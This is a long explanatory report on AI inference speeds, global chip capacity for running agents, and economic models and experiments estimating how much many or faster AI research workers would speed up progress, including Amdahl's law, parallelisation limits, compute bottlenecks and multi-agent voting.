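Most customers get speeds near the slow end of what the hardware allows, because large batches are cheaper. In spot checks in May 2026, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 generated 30 to 35 tokens per second, Claude Opus 4.7 generated 40 to 45 and Gemini 3.1 Pro generated 50 to 60. Vercel, which gives developers access to many models, lists OpenAI's current flagship at 47 tokens per second on its page *GPT-6 Astra*.

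Epoch AI uses a rate of 380 words per minute for human thought, which is roughly 8 tokens per second. Measured in words, the usual services are therefore about four to seven times as fast.

Customers who want more speed can pay for it. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes a setting that runs the same model up to 2.5 times as fast. When Anthropic launched it for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it cost six times the normal price, at $150 per million output tokens instead of $25 (Willison 2026, *Claude*). The price fell to $50 for Opus 4.8 and then to $40 for Opus 5.5. OpenAI also offers a fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol at $60 per million output tokens, with speeds up to 2.5 times as high and a commitment of more than 80 tokens per second for enterprise customers (OpenAI, *Fast mode for API Customers*). Fast mode for GPT-6 Astra costs twice the usual rate, or $100 per million (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*).

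Given SemiAnalysis's measurements, one would expect the price to rise faster than the speed. Anthropic's price may have fallen because its engineers found a cheaper way to serve small batches, or because the company cut its margin.

Much higher speeds usually require different hardware. Nvidia's chips keep a model's parameters in separate stacks of memory, while some specialised chips hold them in SRAM, a faster kind of memory on the chip itself. Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, uses SRAM to run GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports speeds of up to 750 tokens per second, 14 times the standard speed, and Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) adds that only selected customers have access at first. VentureBeat reports that Cerebras also runs Kimi K2.6 at close to 1,000 tokens per second. A single unit for that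 model takes up around 20 racks and serves many users at once, because while one user's token passes through one layer of the model, other users' tokens pass through the other layers.

Amazon runs the two stages on separate chips. Trainium3 processes the prompt, and a new SRAM chip generates the answer. According to Amazon figures reported in *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*, on the Czech trade site Computertrends, the combined system runs Ergo, a new coding model, at up to 2,200 tokens per second, compared with just over 400 on Trainium3 alone. The system has been in limited preview since 1 December.

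Models now run faster on ordinary chips too. Gizchina's *Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro Just Hit 1,000 Tokens Per Second!* (2026) reports that Xiaomi and a partner, TileRT, ran a trillion-parameter model at over 1,000 tokens per second on a standard server with eight chips. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reports that a GB300 NVL72, a later Blackwell rack, ran a single agent at 848 tokens per second, up from 596 about a month earlier. Since the rack was the same, the improvement presumably came from software.

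Xiaomi's speed is well above the 380 tokens per second that Epoch AI's fitted delay would allow. Xiaomi's engineers must have shortened the delay, produced more tokens in each step, or both. The 5-millisecond delay therefore reflects how people were running these models in the benchmark, and better software can run the models faster.

Most of these figures come from companies with products to sell. Even if they are somewhat inflated, single instances have already reached the speeds in two of the forecasts for 2027. Amodei's 10 to 100 times human speed would be about 80 to 840 tokens per second, if measured in tokens, and Dean expected 430 tokens per second at the end of that year. But Dean expected 600,000 copies to run at that speed at the same time, and we can infer little about whether that is possible from a record for one agent. EconoTimes notes that the 848 tokens per second it reports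 is not the combined output of the rack.

### Why tokens per second is not speed of work

As METR's tests of GPT-5 showed, a model may need far more tokens than a person for the same job. If a single instance had to write GPT-5's 100,000 to a million tokens for an hour of human work, the time would depend on its speed as follows:

| Service | Tokens per second | Multiple of human thinking speed | Time for an hour of human work |
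|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 47 | 6 | 35 minutes to 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 750 | 90 | 2 to 22 minutes |
| Ergo on Trainium3SR | 2,200 | 260 | 45 seconds to 8 minutes |

These times are illustrative, since newer models may need more or fewer tokens than GPT-5 did. But they show that an instance can write six times as fast as a person thinks and still take six times as long to do the job. At 750 tokens per second, it would do the job between 3 and 27 times as fast as the person, well short of 90.

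An instance also has to process its prompt before it can start answering. Anthropic states that fast mode speeds up output but does not shorten the time to the first token, so it helps little on tasks with long documents and short answers. According to VentureBeat, Cerebras took 5.6 seconds to complete a 500-token response from Kimi K2.6, although generating 500 tokens at its usual speed takes only about half a second. The other five seconds presumably went to processing the prompt and reasoning before the answer.

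An agent (a model that uses tools such as a browser or a code editor to carry out a task) spends part of its time waiting for those tools. Suppose a programming job takes an hour, including 20 minutes to run tests. Even an infinitely fast model would need those 20 minutes, so the job could become at most three times as fast. Faster chips might shorten the tests, but only if the tests run on those chips. How much such waiting would slow AI research is a question for the formal models of research.

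### How many tokens the world's chips could write

Epoch AI scaled up its estimate for one rack to all the GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. There were about 3.4 million of them, enough for 48,000 racks and roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The total depends heavily on how much the model has to read for each request:

| Tokens read and written per request | Output tokens per second | Instances at 35 tokens per second |
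|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

The last column is the output divided by 35 tokens per second, the lowest speed Epoch AI thinks users would accept. The table assumes that every chip runs Kimi K2.6. That model was 8 points behind GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index in May and is probably much smaller, so the same chips would run fewer instances of a leading model.

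The middle row is close to what coding agents typically read per request, and the bottom row is a long session. At that length, the same chips support one-fortieth as many instances as they do with short requests.

### Why long tasks shrink the population most

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give the cost of processing one token as approximately:

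**FLOP per token = 2 × parameters + 2 × layers × attention width × context length**

A prompt that is 16 times as long needs more than 16 times as much arithmetic because of the second term, which covers attention. In Epoch AI's example, the model writes only 1,000 tokens after this longer prompt. Longer prompts also mean that fewer users are needed to keep the arithmetic units fully busy, 130 with prompts of 25,000 tokens compared with 869 with prompts of 8,000.

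Long tasks also use up memory. Even compressed, Kimi K2.6's cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token, or 280 megabytes for a prompt of 8,000 tokens and 4.5 gigabytes for one of 128,000. A GB200 rack has 12.9 terabytes left after loading the parameters, enough for about 46,000 of the smaller caches but only 2,900 of the larger ones. An agent's context grows as it opens files and receives the results of its commands, so a rack that can hold tens of thousands of agents at the start of a job may have room for only a few thousand by the end.

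Epoch AI's lowest figure probably overstates the computation needed, because it treats every request as new. An agent sends nearly the same text again at each step, with a little added at the end, so the operator can reuse the cache from the step before. In recorded coding sessions, SemiAnalysis found that most of each request came from the cache. But SemiAnalysis also notes that long conversations strain the chips' own memory, so operators have to move some caches to slower memory or disks and bring them back when the agent needs them. Memory therefore still limits how many long tasks can run at once.

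AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, now measures this population directly. It replays real coding sessions on a system to determine how many agents the system can run per megawatt while each meets a speed target.

### Supply and demand

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the world's AI chips is growing 3.4-fold a year and their memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. In the long run, the slower-growing of the two limits how many tokens the world can generate with a given model, so Epoch expects that number to grow 3.4-fold a year.

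Capacity for long tasks has recently grown faster than that. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that compares chips by their memory and the connections between them as well as their FLOP/s. Using this index, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026, while computing power at 8-bit precision grew 2.6-fold. The index assumes an agent with 262,000 tokens already in its cache and about 1,000 new ones to process, according to a Russian article on the estimate, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). By this measure, one GB300 chip has the capacity of eight of Nvidia's earlier H200s.

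Epoch AI doesn't expect growth to continue at that rate. The same article puts the next step, from the GB300 to Nvidia's Vera Rubin VR200, at about 2.2-fold per chip. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* gives Nvidia's own figure as 2.5 to 3.7 times, but the new chip also draws 2,300 watts, compared with 1,400 for the GB300. The index is also theoretical, and a test with the newer model Kimi K3 reached only about half the throughput the index predicted for the GB300.

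Demand is growing even faster than supply. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens per second, and the research group Exponential View estimates about 5 billion for all providers together. Both totals have grown roughly tenfold a year. They probably consist mostly of input tokens, so the Blackwell chips could still have handled all of them in May if the requests were short. If demand keeps growing tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply will roughly triple each year.

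For long tasks, the margin is already small or gone. Epoch AI calculates that if all the software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, the Blackwell chips could supply 500 million. Some engineers' use is also growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month.

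Epoch AI calls its demand figures highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how much traffic goes to small, cheap models. It expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models and push everyday users towards smaller ones, which are improving quickly. By May, Anthropic had already reduced customers' quotas at peak hours.

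## Formal models and thought experiments on what more or faster workers add

Chips determine how many AI workers a company could run, but that number alone doesn't determine how much more the workers would achieve than a few thousand people. Nobody has yet put millions of capable agents on a single research project, so economists and forecasters have relied on simple models, thought experiments and interviews. Most of this work is about AI research, because extra workers there might also build better AI.

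### Three simple models

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run in parallel. The same is true of workers. If a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence and N workers divide the rest perfectly, Amdahl's law gives:

**speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)**

If a job takes 100 hours of work and 5 of those hours have to happen in sequence, ten workers finish it in 14.5 hours, a hundred in about 6 and a million in slightly more than 5. Adding workers can't speed it up more than 20 times.

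Economists who study research usually assume a more gradual loss. In their models, the rate of progress is proportional to the number of workers raised to the power λ, the parallelisation exponent. λ is below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some work and have to coordinate, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. With 50 times the workers, progress is about 15 times as fast if λ is 0.7 and about 5 times as fast if λ is 0.4, which is near the low end of the values forecasters use.

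Workers who make the same mistakes are also worth less together. Suppose N agents estimate the same quantity with equal accuracy, and a coordinator averages their answers. If their errors are independent, the average has 1/N of the variance of a single answer. If the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ, it has (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N of the variance. The number of independent agents that would do equally well is the effective team size:

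**effective team size = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)**

At a correlation of 0.1, either a thousand or a million agents are equivalent to about ten independent ones, because the effective size can never exceed 1/ρ. Survey statisticians make the same correction when they interview several people from one household. The formula applies to judgement, as in forecasting or reviewing a plan, but not to agents that each write a different part of a program. It also matters less where a reliable test can pick out one right answer from a thousand wrong ones.

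For copies of one model, the correlation could be high. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, suggests in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He calls the shared biases of today's instances a severe limitation.

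The models give these results, compared with a single worker:

| Workers | Amdahl's law, 5% in sequence | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.4 | Effective team size, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| 50 | 14 | 15 | 4.8 | 8.5 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 126 | 16 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 16,000 | 250 | 10 |

The results differ by a factor of about three at 50 workers and 1,600 at a million, so we can't learn much about very large teams from measurements on small ones.

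The models also differ on how much a company that is already large gains from more workers. Under Amdahl's law, if 5 per cent of AI research had to happen in sequence, a laboratory with 4,000 researchers would already work at 19.9 times the speed of one researcher, and expanding to 200,000 would increase its speed by only half a per cent. Yet the leading laboratories have roughly doubled or tripled their staff each year, presumably because they expect new people to start new projects as well as share the old ones. If so, Amdahl's law applied to a single fixed job describes research poorly.

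### What faster workers add

Making workers faster avoids most of these losses, as Grace's comparison of speed and number suggested. To match a team whose members all think 50 times faster, an ordinary team would need about 270 times as many people at λ = 0.7 and about 18,000 times as many at λ = 0.4.

An operator still has to give up instances to gain speed. If progress is speed multiplied by number to the power λ, replacing 8,690 instances with 869 that run ten times as fast gives four times the progress at λ = 0.4 and twice the progress at λ = 0.7. This is the best trade the uncorrected hardware formula allows. In SemiAnalysis's measurements, a 2.2-fold gain in speed meant a 27-fold drop in the number of instances. At that rate, the slower, larger team makes more progress at either value of λ.

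Faster thinking also does not shorten the time spent waiting. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies Amdahl's law to science by treating everything AI cannot accelerate as fixed. If AI does 40 per cent of the work 90 times faster, the whole gets done only about 65 per cent faster, and infinitely fast AI would barely improve on that. He calls this simplistic because it assumes that the bottlenecks stay as they are. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* offers a more general model, in which a field's speed-up depends on the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. The speed-up can therefore be very different for cancer drugs and for software.

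Some delays come from other people, such as customers, suppliers and regulators, who work at human speed, and others are physical. *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, a model of how fast AI could expand industry, assumes that AI removes all regulatory delay and builds everything at the fastest pace yet demonstrated. It still includes a construction lag for each sector, plus time to get complex plants such as chip factories running properly.

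In AI research, the main wait is for training runs and experiments. Each one includes calculations that depend on earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but can shorten each experiment only so far. Trammell notes that faster chips would help with this limit, but more chips alone would not. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies this limit to AI that improves AI. It calls the time that each round of improvement takes the generation time. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, capability can still grow faster than exponentially, but it cannot become infinite at a finite date, however large each improvement is.

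### When more workers lead to still more workers

Most forecasts of this feedback loop use an equation from the economist Charles Jones (1995):

**rate of progress = δ × workers^λ × technology^(1 − β)**

Here δ is the productivity of a researcher, and β measures how much harder ideas get to find as technology advances. Forethought explains that forecasters adapt this to AI by measuring technology as algorithmic efficiency, which determines how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do. Once AI does all the research, the number of workers equals computing power multiplied by efficiency. If the stock of chips is fixed, the growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to efficiency raised to the power λ − β.

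If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. With β at 0.5 and λ at 0.7, doubling efficiency raises the growth rate by 15 per cent, so progress accelerates until something outside the equation stops it. With λ at 0.4, the same doubling lowers the growth rate by 7 per cent. The parallelisation exponent can therefore determine whether a population of AI researchers grows explosively or at a falling rate, as well as how much the first researchers achieve.

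*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements that allow more AI workers from improvements that make them more capable. In its model, higher capability raises the limit on what automated research can achieve but adds no labour to reach it. More efficient algorithms add that labour, as population growth does in the economics of human research. Without efficiency gains, the number of AI researchers stays fixed, and a fixed population can't sustain exponential growth in this kind of model. Growth also slows if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly.

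In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add feedback from the wider economy, where higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors lead to a mathematical singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

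### Trammell's limit on dividing research

Trammell argues that standard growth models wrongly assume research can be split among any number of researchers working at once. A factory that doubles all its inputs can make twice as many goods by repeating what it already does. Two research teams that do the same work produce only one set of discoveries, because a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing. Setting λ below 1 allows for some of this duplication, but each doubling of the workforce still speeds up progress by the same proportion (32 per cent at λ = 0.4), however many researchers there already are. The models therefore imply that enough researchers could advance technology by any amount in however short a time.

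Trammell considers this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many of today's engineers joined it, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. If they had an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once. He calls such aids "parallelization technology", which covers anything that helps people or AIs divide research, carry it out, coordinate it and combine the results. Another example is Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. In his model, whichever is scarcer sets the pace:

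**effective research input = the smaller of research input and what parallelisation technology can absorb**

If a laboratory's tools could keep only 100,000 workers usefully busy, it would gain nothing from having seven million until it improved the tools. Improving the tools is also research, so it has the same limits.

What follows depends on how quickly parallelisation technology improves once AI does the research:

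1. If it keeps up with the growth in research input, the standard models are right after all.
2. If it improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than research input, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
3. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell thinks that past research usually had too few researchers rather than too few ways to use them, so historical growth rates contain little information about the second limit. But if the efficiency of AI algorithms has grown more slowly than the research input behind it, there will be no explosion on a fixed stock of chips in his model either. If it has grown faster, whether there is an explosion still depends on how quickly parallelisation technology improves.

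He also gives reasons why AI teams might coordinate better than human ones. New instances can start with identical parameters and context, so they need no education or training, and they can share code and experiment logs directly. He therefore expects a large one-time rise in the number of researchers who can work together usefully when AIs replace people. AI workers also presumably won't leave to found competitors, and some growth models suggest that keeping workers from leaving in this way would help technology a great deal. Developers may eventually be able to train instances to differ more in how they think than people do.

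Identical parameters make it easier for AI instances to understand each other's work, but also make them more likely to make the same mistakes. Developers who train instances to be more diverse may have to give up some of this ease of coordination.

Some limit of the kind Trammell describes must exist, because even a very large team can't finish a task in a minute if it takes many steps that each depend on the one before. But he has no estimate of how high the limit is. If a billion AI researchers could work productively with today's tools, the limit wouldn't affect a company with seven million. Trammell says that researchers have barely studied the question, and he still thinks automated R&D will probably lead to a technological explosion.

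### Whether AI researchers would run short of experiments

As Dean's forecast assumed, automated researchers would also need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Sceptics about automated research conclude that if AI researchers suddenly became abundant, they would spend most of their time waiting for chips. The AI researchers could choose and design their experiments better, but that gain would eventually run out, while ideas would keep getting harder to find.

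Economists express this with a formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other, known as the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) model. Applied to AI research, with equal weight on both inputs, it is:

**pace of progress = (½ × labour^q + ½ × compute^q)^(1/q)**

Labour, compute and the pace of progress all start at 1, meaning today's level. The parameter q measures how easily one input can replace the other. (Economists usually write it as ρ, which here already stands for correlation.) If q is negative, the scarcer input limits progress however much there is of the other. With compute fixed, adding labour has these effects:

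| q | 50 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 32 | no limit |
| −0.2 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

An often-cited study of American manufacturing, by Oberfield and Raval (2014), implies a q of about −0.4. If that figure held for AI research, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers without more chips could speed up progress by less than a factor of six.

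There are good reasons to doubt this figure. Manufacturing is very different from AI research, and economists have measured q over modest changes in labour and capital, whereas AI could increase research labour a thousandfold or more. The formula also assumes that labour and compute are in balance today. If a world had today's chips but only one mediocre, slow-thinking AI researcher, he could make the same assumption about his own world and conclude that a billion geniuses would make progress only a few times faster than he does. Yet the real AI industry is already far ahead of him. Defenders of the model reply that companies pay very high salaries for top researchers while those researchers keep asking for more chips, so neither labour nor compute can be worthless at present.

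The model is harder to reconcile with history. Between 2012 and 2025, the compute available for AI experiments grew by roughly eight orders of magnitude, while human labour grew by three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, labour should by now be such a severe bottleneck that more chips would be almost useless. Companies should also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips got cheaper, but that share has not shrunk.

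This objection is weaker if the model's second input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs have grown about as fast as the laboratories' stocks of chips, or faster, so a laboratory can run no more such experiments than it could ten years ago. This version also explains why companies spend so much on compute, since they need ever more of it to run the same number of experiments. But a laboratory with abundant AI researchers might develop a smaller AI model, on which it could run many full-size tests, and accept the loss from the smaller scale.

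The available data do not show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu (2025) used spending at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to examine how the ratio of compute to staff changed with their relative prices. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity of substitution was 2.6, which means labour can easily replace compute. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead, it was −0.1. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically close to zero, the value at which neither input can replace the other. They had to guess many of the inputs and assumed a constant ratio of research compute to training compute. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

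A shortage of compute could prevent an explosion even without a fixed ceiling. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* considers the case where q is zero and compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises research effort by only 26 per cent. This cuts the returns that drive the feedback loop to about a third, below the level needed for progress to accelerate. The result depends on rough growth rates for one laboratory's inputs and output, and the post calls the available measures of both flawed.

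Cunningham and colleagues study how much research productivity rises as models improve, without specifying how labour and compute combine. They calculate that the feedback loop between better models and faster research would sustain itself if each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Using the speed-ups that engineers report, they estimate that each point has added about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and they think the figure is rising.

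That estimate leaves out research taste, the ability to pick the experiments most worth running. *TasteVal* (2026) compares the taste of AI systems and human experts, and argues that better taste gets more progress from each unit of experimental compute. If so, making AI researchers smarter could partly make up for a shortage of chips in a way that adding more of them could not. The study finds that taste doubles with every 4.6 points of capability on the index, instead of the roughly 8 that one set of forecasters had assumed. With the new figure in the forecasters' model, the share of simulations in which better taste alone produces ever faster progress rises from 51 to 88 per cent. That result also depends on an assumption about the components of taste that the study did not measure.

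### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, approaches the same dispute by asking what would happen if AI companies had less labour than they do. His *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three imaginary companies with the same total amount of computation:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
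| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | median at an AI company | as at a leading AI company | all world-class |
| Chips (H100s) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| H100-years of computation | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI has taken over its research, with 200,000 copies that each work 50 times as fast as a person. Both figures come from the AI 2027 scenario, and the 50-fold speed includes a factor of three for working day and night and an allowance for better coordination. The copies experience one calendar year as 50 years, so the table gives AutomatedCorp fewer chips, which do the same total computation over those 50 years.

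Greenblatt asks how long NormalCorp would need to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. SlowCorp has about 16 person-years of labour, compared with NormalCorp's 4,000, and its staff are less able. He guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp involves the same gain in speed, a larger gain in numbers and another gain in quality. So he argues that AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is about 20 times.

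Anyone who believes that SlowCorp would be crippled but AutomatedCorp would hardly be faster than a company today has to explain why the returns to labour fall off just above the present level. Greenblatt considers the possibility that researchers will soon be running the best possible experiments, so that better researchers could not improve on their choices. He replies that aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than us could say the same about their own research, and they would be wrong. Without direct evidence that we are close to the limit, he sees no reason to assume that the claim is true of us.

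One commenter on the post pointed out an important difference between the two steps. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and too little time for even one normal training run. It would do badly partly because today's methods suit companies with far more labour per chip. If AI research had always worked under SlowCorp's conditions, training runs would finish in a day and software would handle most of the routine tuning. SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but perhaps not ten times slower, in which case the comparison supports a smaller gain for AutomatedCorp. AutomatedCorp would also have to adapt its methods, but it would have 50 years of working time to do so.

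Another reader thought a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and that the difficulty of managing them would grow faster than their number. He considered a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one. The reply was that AutomatedCorp's main advantage is speed. Even at λ = 0.4, where having 50 times as many workers is worth only about a fivefold gain in speed, each worker would still be 50 times as fast.

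The argument can show that two beliefs are hard to reconcile, but its numbers are guesses. Nobody has observed a SlowCorp, so the estimate of a tenth is no better founded than the estimate of 20 times that depends on it. The comparison also covers only the start of automation. If further AI progress quickly becomes harder, a laboratory could begin at 20 times the usual pace and slow down within months. Greenblatt doubts that this would cancel most of the gain, and expects at least three years' worth of overall AI progress in the first year after a speed-up of more than 20 times.

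### Interviews with AI researchers

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, held in March 2024. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each person at their company, with the same skills as that person but thinking 30 times as fast. This would mean 900 times as much thinking. The copies would have their own chips, and the compute for experiments and training would keep growing as before. Each researcher first considered a large project from their own past, then the progress of the whole field:

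| Researcher | Speed-up of the past project | Progress of the field | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years' progress in 2 years, 10 in 4 or 5, 30 in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' progress in 18 months | 3 times |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 60 years' progress in 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' progress in under 4 months, 10 in 3 or 4 years | 2.5 to 10 times |
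| 5 | no estimate | 3 years' progress in 1 year, 10 in 1 or 2 | 3 to 10 times |

Forethought summarises the researchers' estimates as progress 2 to 20 times as fast. If duplication were the only obstacle, 30 copies at 30 times the speed would make progress 117 times as fast at λ = 0.4 and 324 times as fast at λ = 0.7. The researchers gave much lower figures, which implies some other limit, and most of them said it was the time needed to run experiments. One said that his company already had experiments waiting for chips.

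The researchers disagreed about how far better thinking could get round this. One estimated that eliminating bugs from experiments would speed up the experimental part of a project by 5 per cent, while two others estimated a speedup of two to five times. Estimates of the speedup from running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible ranged from 5 per cent to tenfold. But small experiments can mislead. One researcher noted that training a model on human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a company that tested the method only on small models could have rejected it.

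They also disagreed about coordination. One expected large gains if AI workers avoided the conflicting goals and slow communication of human companies. Another worried that AI copies would create work for one another, such as code to review, so adding more of them might slow a project down. Extra workers might speed up research that needs few chips, such as fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a small set of examples) and writing software that helps a model use tools. Robotics research would still have to wait for data from the physical world.

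People who run experiments for a living can judge well what delays them now, so their agreement about chips deserves some weight. But they have never worked with 900 times as much thought, and their estimates differ by a factor of about ten. Forethought also found all five through its authors' professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress.

### How to measure the limits

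Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient, and a fixed time to work on it. Researchers could see how large a group can get before its agents mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination software raises that limit. The fixed time matters because the remaining improvements might get harder to find in a longer study, which would slow progress regardless of group size.

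His underlying paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, suggests examining past improvements to NanoGPT training as well. If most of them work independently, a large team could have found them at the same time. If many work only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in order, and extra workers would have helped much less.

Compute needs a separate test, since a team of agents may stop improving for lack of chips rather than ideas. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers. If those with small budgets made almost as much progress as those with large ones, labour would be a good substitute for chips, and the low ceilings in the CES model would look much less likely.

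## Controlled experiments on teams of AI agents

How much an extra AI agent adds depends on factors such as how often agents make the same mistakes and how much effort they spend on coordination. Forecasters have mostly had to guess these quantities, but experiments can measure some of them in small teams. Researchers usually give the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model, then compare how often each succeeds.

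A team can use its extra members in three main ways, and it may do well at one and badly at another. In repeated sampling, every agent attempts the whole task alone, and a test or a judge picks the best attempt. In voting, every agent answers the same question and the team adopts the most common answer, sometimes after the agents read and debate each other's answers. In divided labour, agents work on different parts of the task and pass their results to one another.

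### Repeated sampling

Suppose an agent solves a hard programming problem in one attempt out of a hundred. If p is its chance of success in one attempt and its attempts are independent, then after k attempts:

**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

If each independent attempt at a program has a 1 per cent chance of being correct, 100 attempts will include a correct one 63 per cent of the time, and 500 will 99 per cent of the time. A team with a complete set of tests gets the full benefit, because it can run every program and keep one that works. If a team has no way to check its answers, it has to pick one at random and will be right 1 per cent of the time, however many attempts it makes.

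Many real checks are useful but imperfect. Suppose a test accepts every correct program and also 1 per cent of the wrong ones. If about five of 500 attempts are correct, about five wrong ones will also pass, so the team's final choice is right only half the time. The team needs a better test rather than more attempts, because even with 5,000 attempts, correct and wrong programs would pass in the same proportion.

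Repeated sampling therefore suits formal proofs, which software can check line by line, and programs with thorough tests. It is much less useful for choosing a research direction, since nobody can judge the choice until long afterwards. It also doesn't help with problems that the model has no chance of solving, however many attempts it makes.

In *Agents Running in Parallel Get There Faster*, a letter in his newsletter, the AI researcher Andrew Ng gives the example of CodeMonkeys, which generates many candidate programs in parallel. He notes that a single agent can also improve its answer by thinking for longer, but this makes the user wait, whereas parallel attempts take little more time than one.

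### Voting, debate and effective team size

Voting can improve accuracy without a way to check answers, but only if the voters make different mistakes. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, a majority of eleven is right about 75 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. On questions with many possible answers, the correct one can win with much less than half the vote if the wrong votes are split among different answers.

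Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how far copies of a model fall short of independent voters. (The effect is named after Maximilien Ringelmann, whose 1913 study described how each person contributes less as a working group grows.) They tested teams of 1 to 30 agents, most of them running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used 724 hard multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 1,017 arithmetic word problems from GSM-Hard.

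Each agent first answered alone and then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, it read the other agents' answers before revising. In the self-correction condition, it read only its own earlier answer. In the placebo condition, it read answers to unrelated questions.

Their law starts from the survey statisticians' formula for effective team size, but allows the correlation between agents to change as the team grows:

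**correlation in a team of N agents = c ÷ N^β**

**effective team size = N ÷ (1 + c × (N − 1) ÷ N^β)**

The parameter c describes how alike the agents' answers are, and β describes how quickly this likeness fades in larger teams. There are three cases:

1. If β is 0, a large team is as uniform as a small one, and its effective size can never exceed 1/c.
2. If β is between 0 and 1, effective size keeps growing, but ever more slowly. At β = 0.25, a large team needs 16 times as many agents to double its effective size.
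3. If β is 1 or more, effective size grows in proportion to the number of agents.

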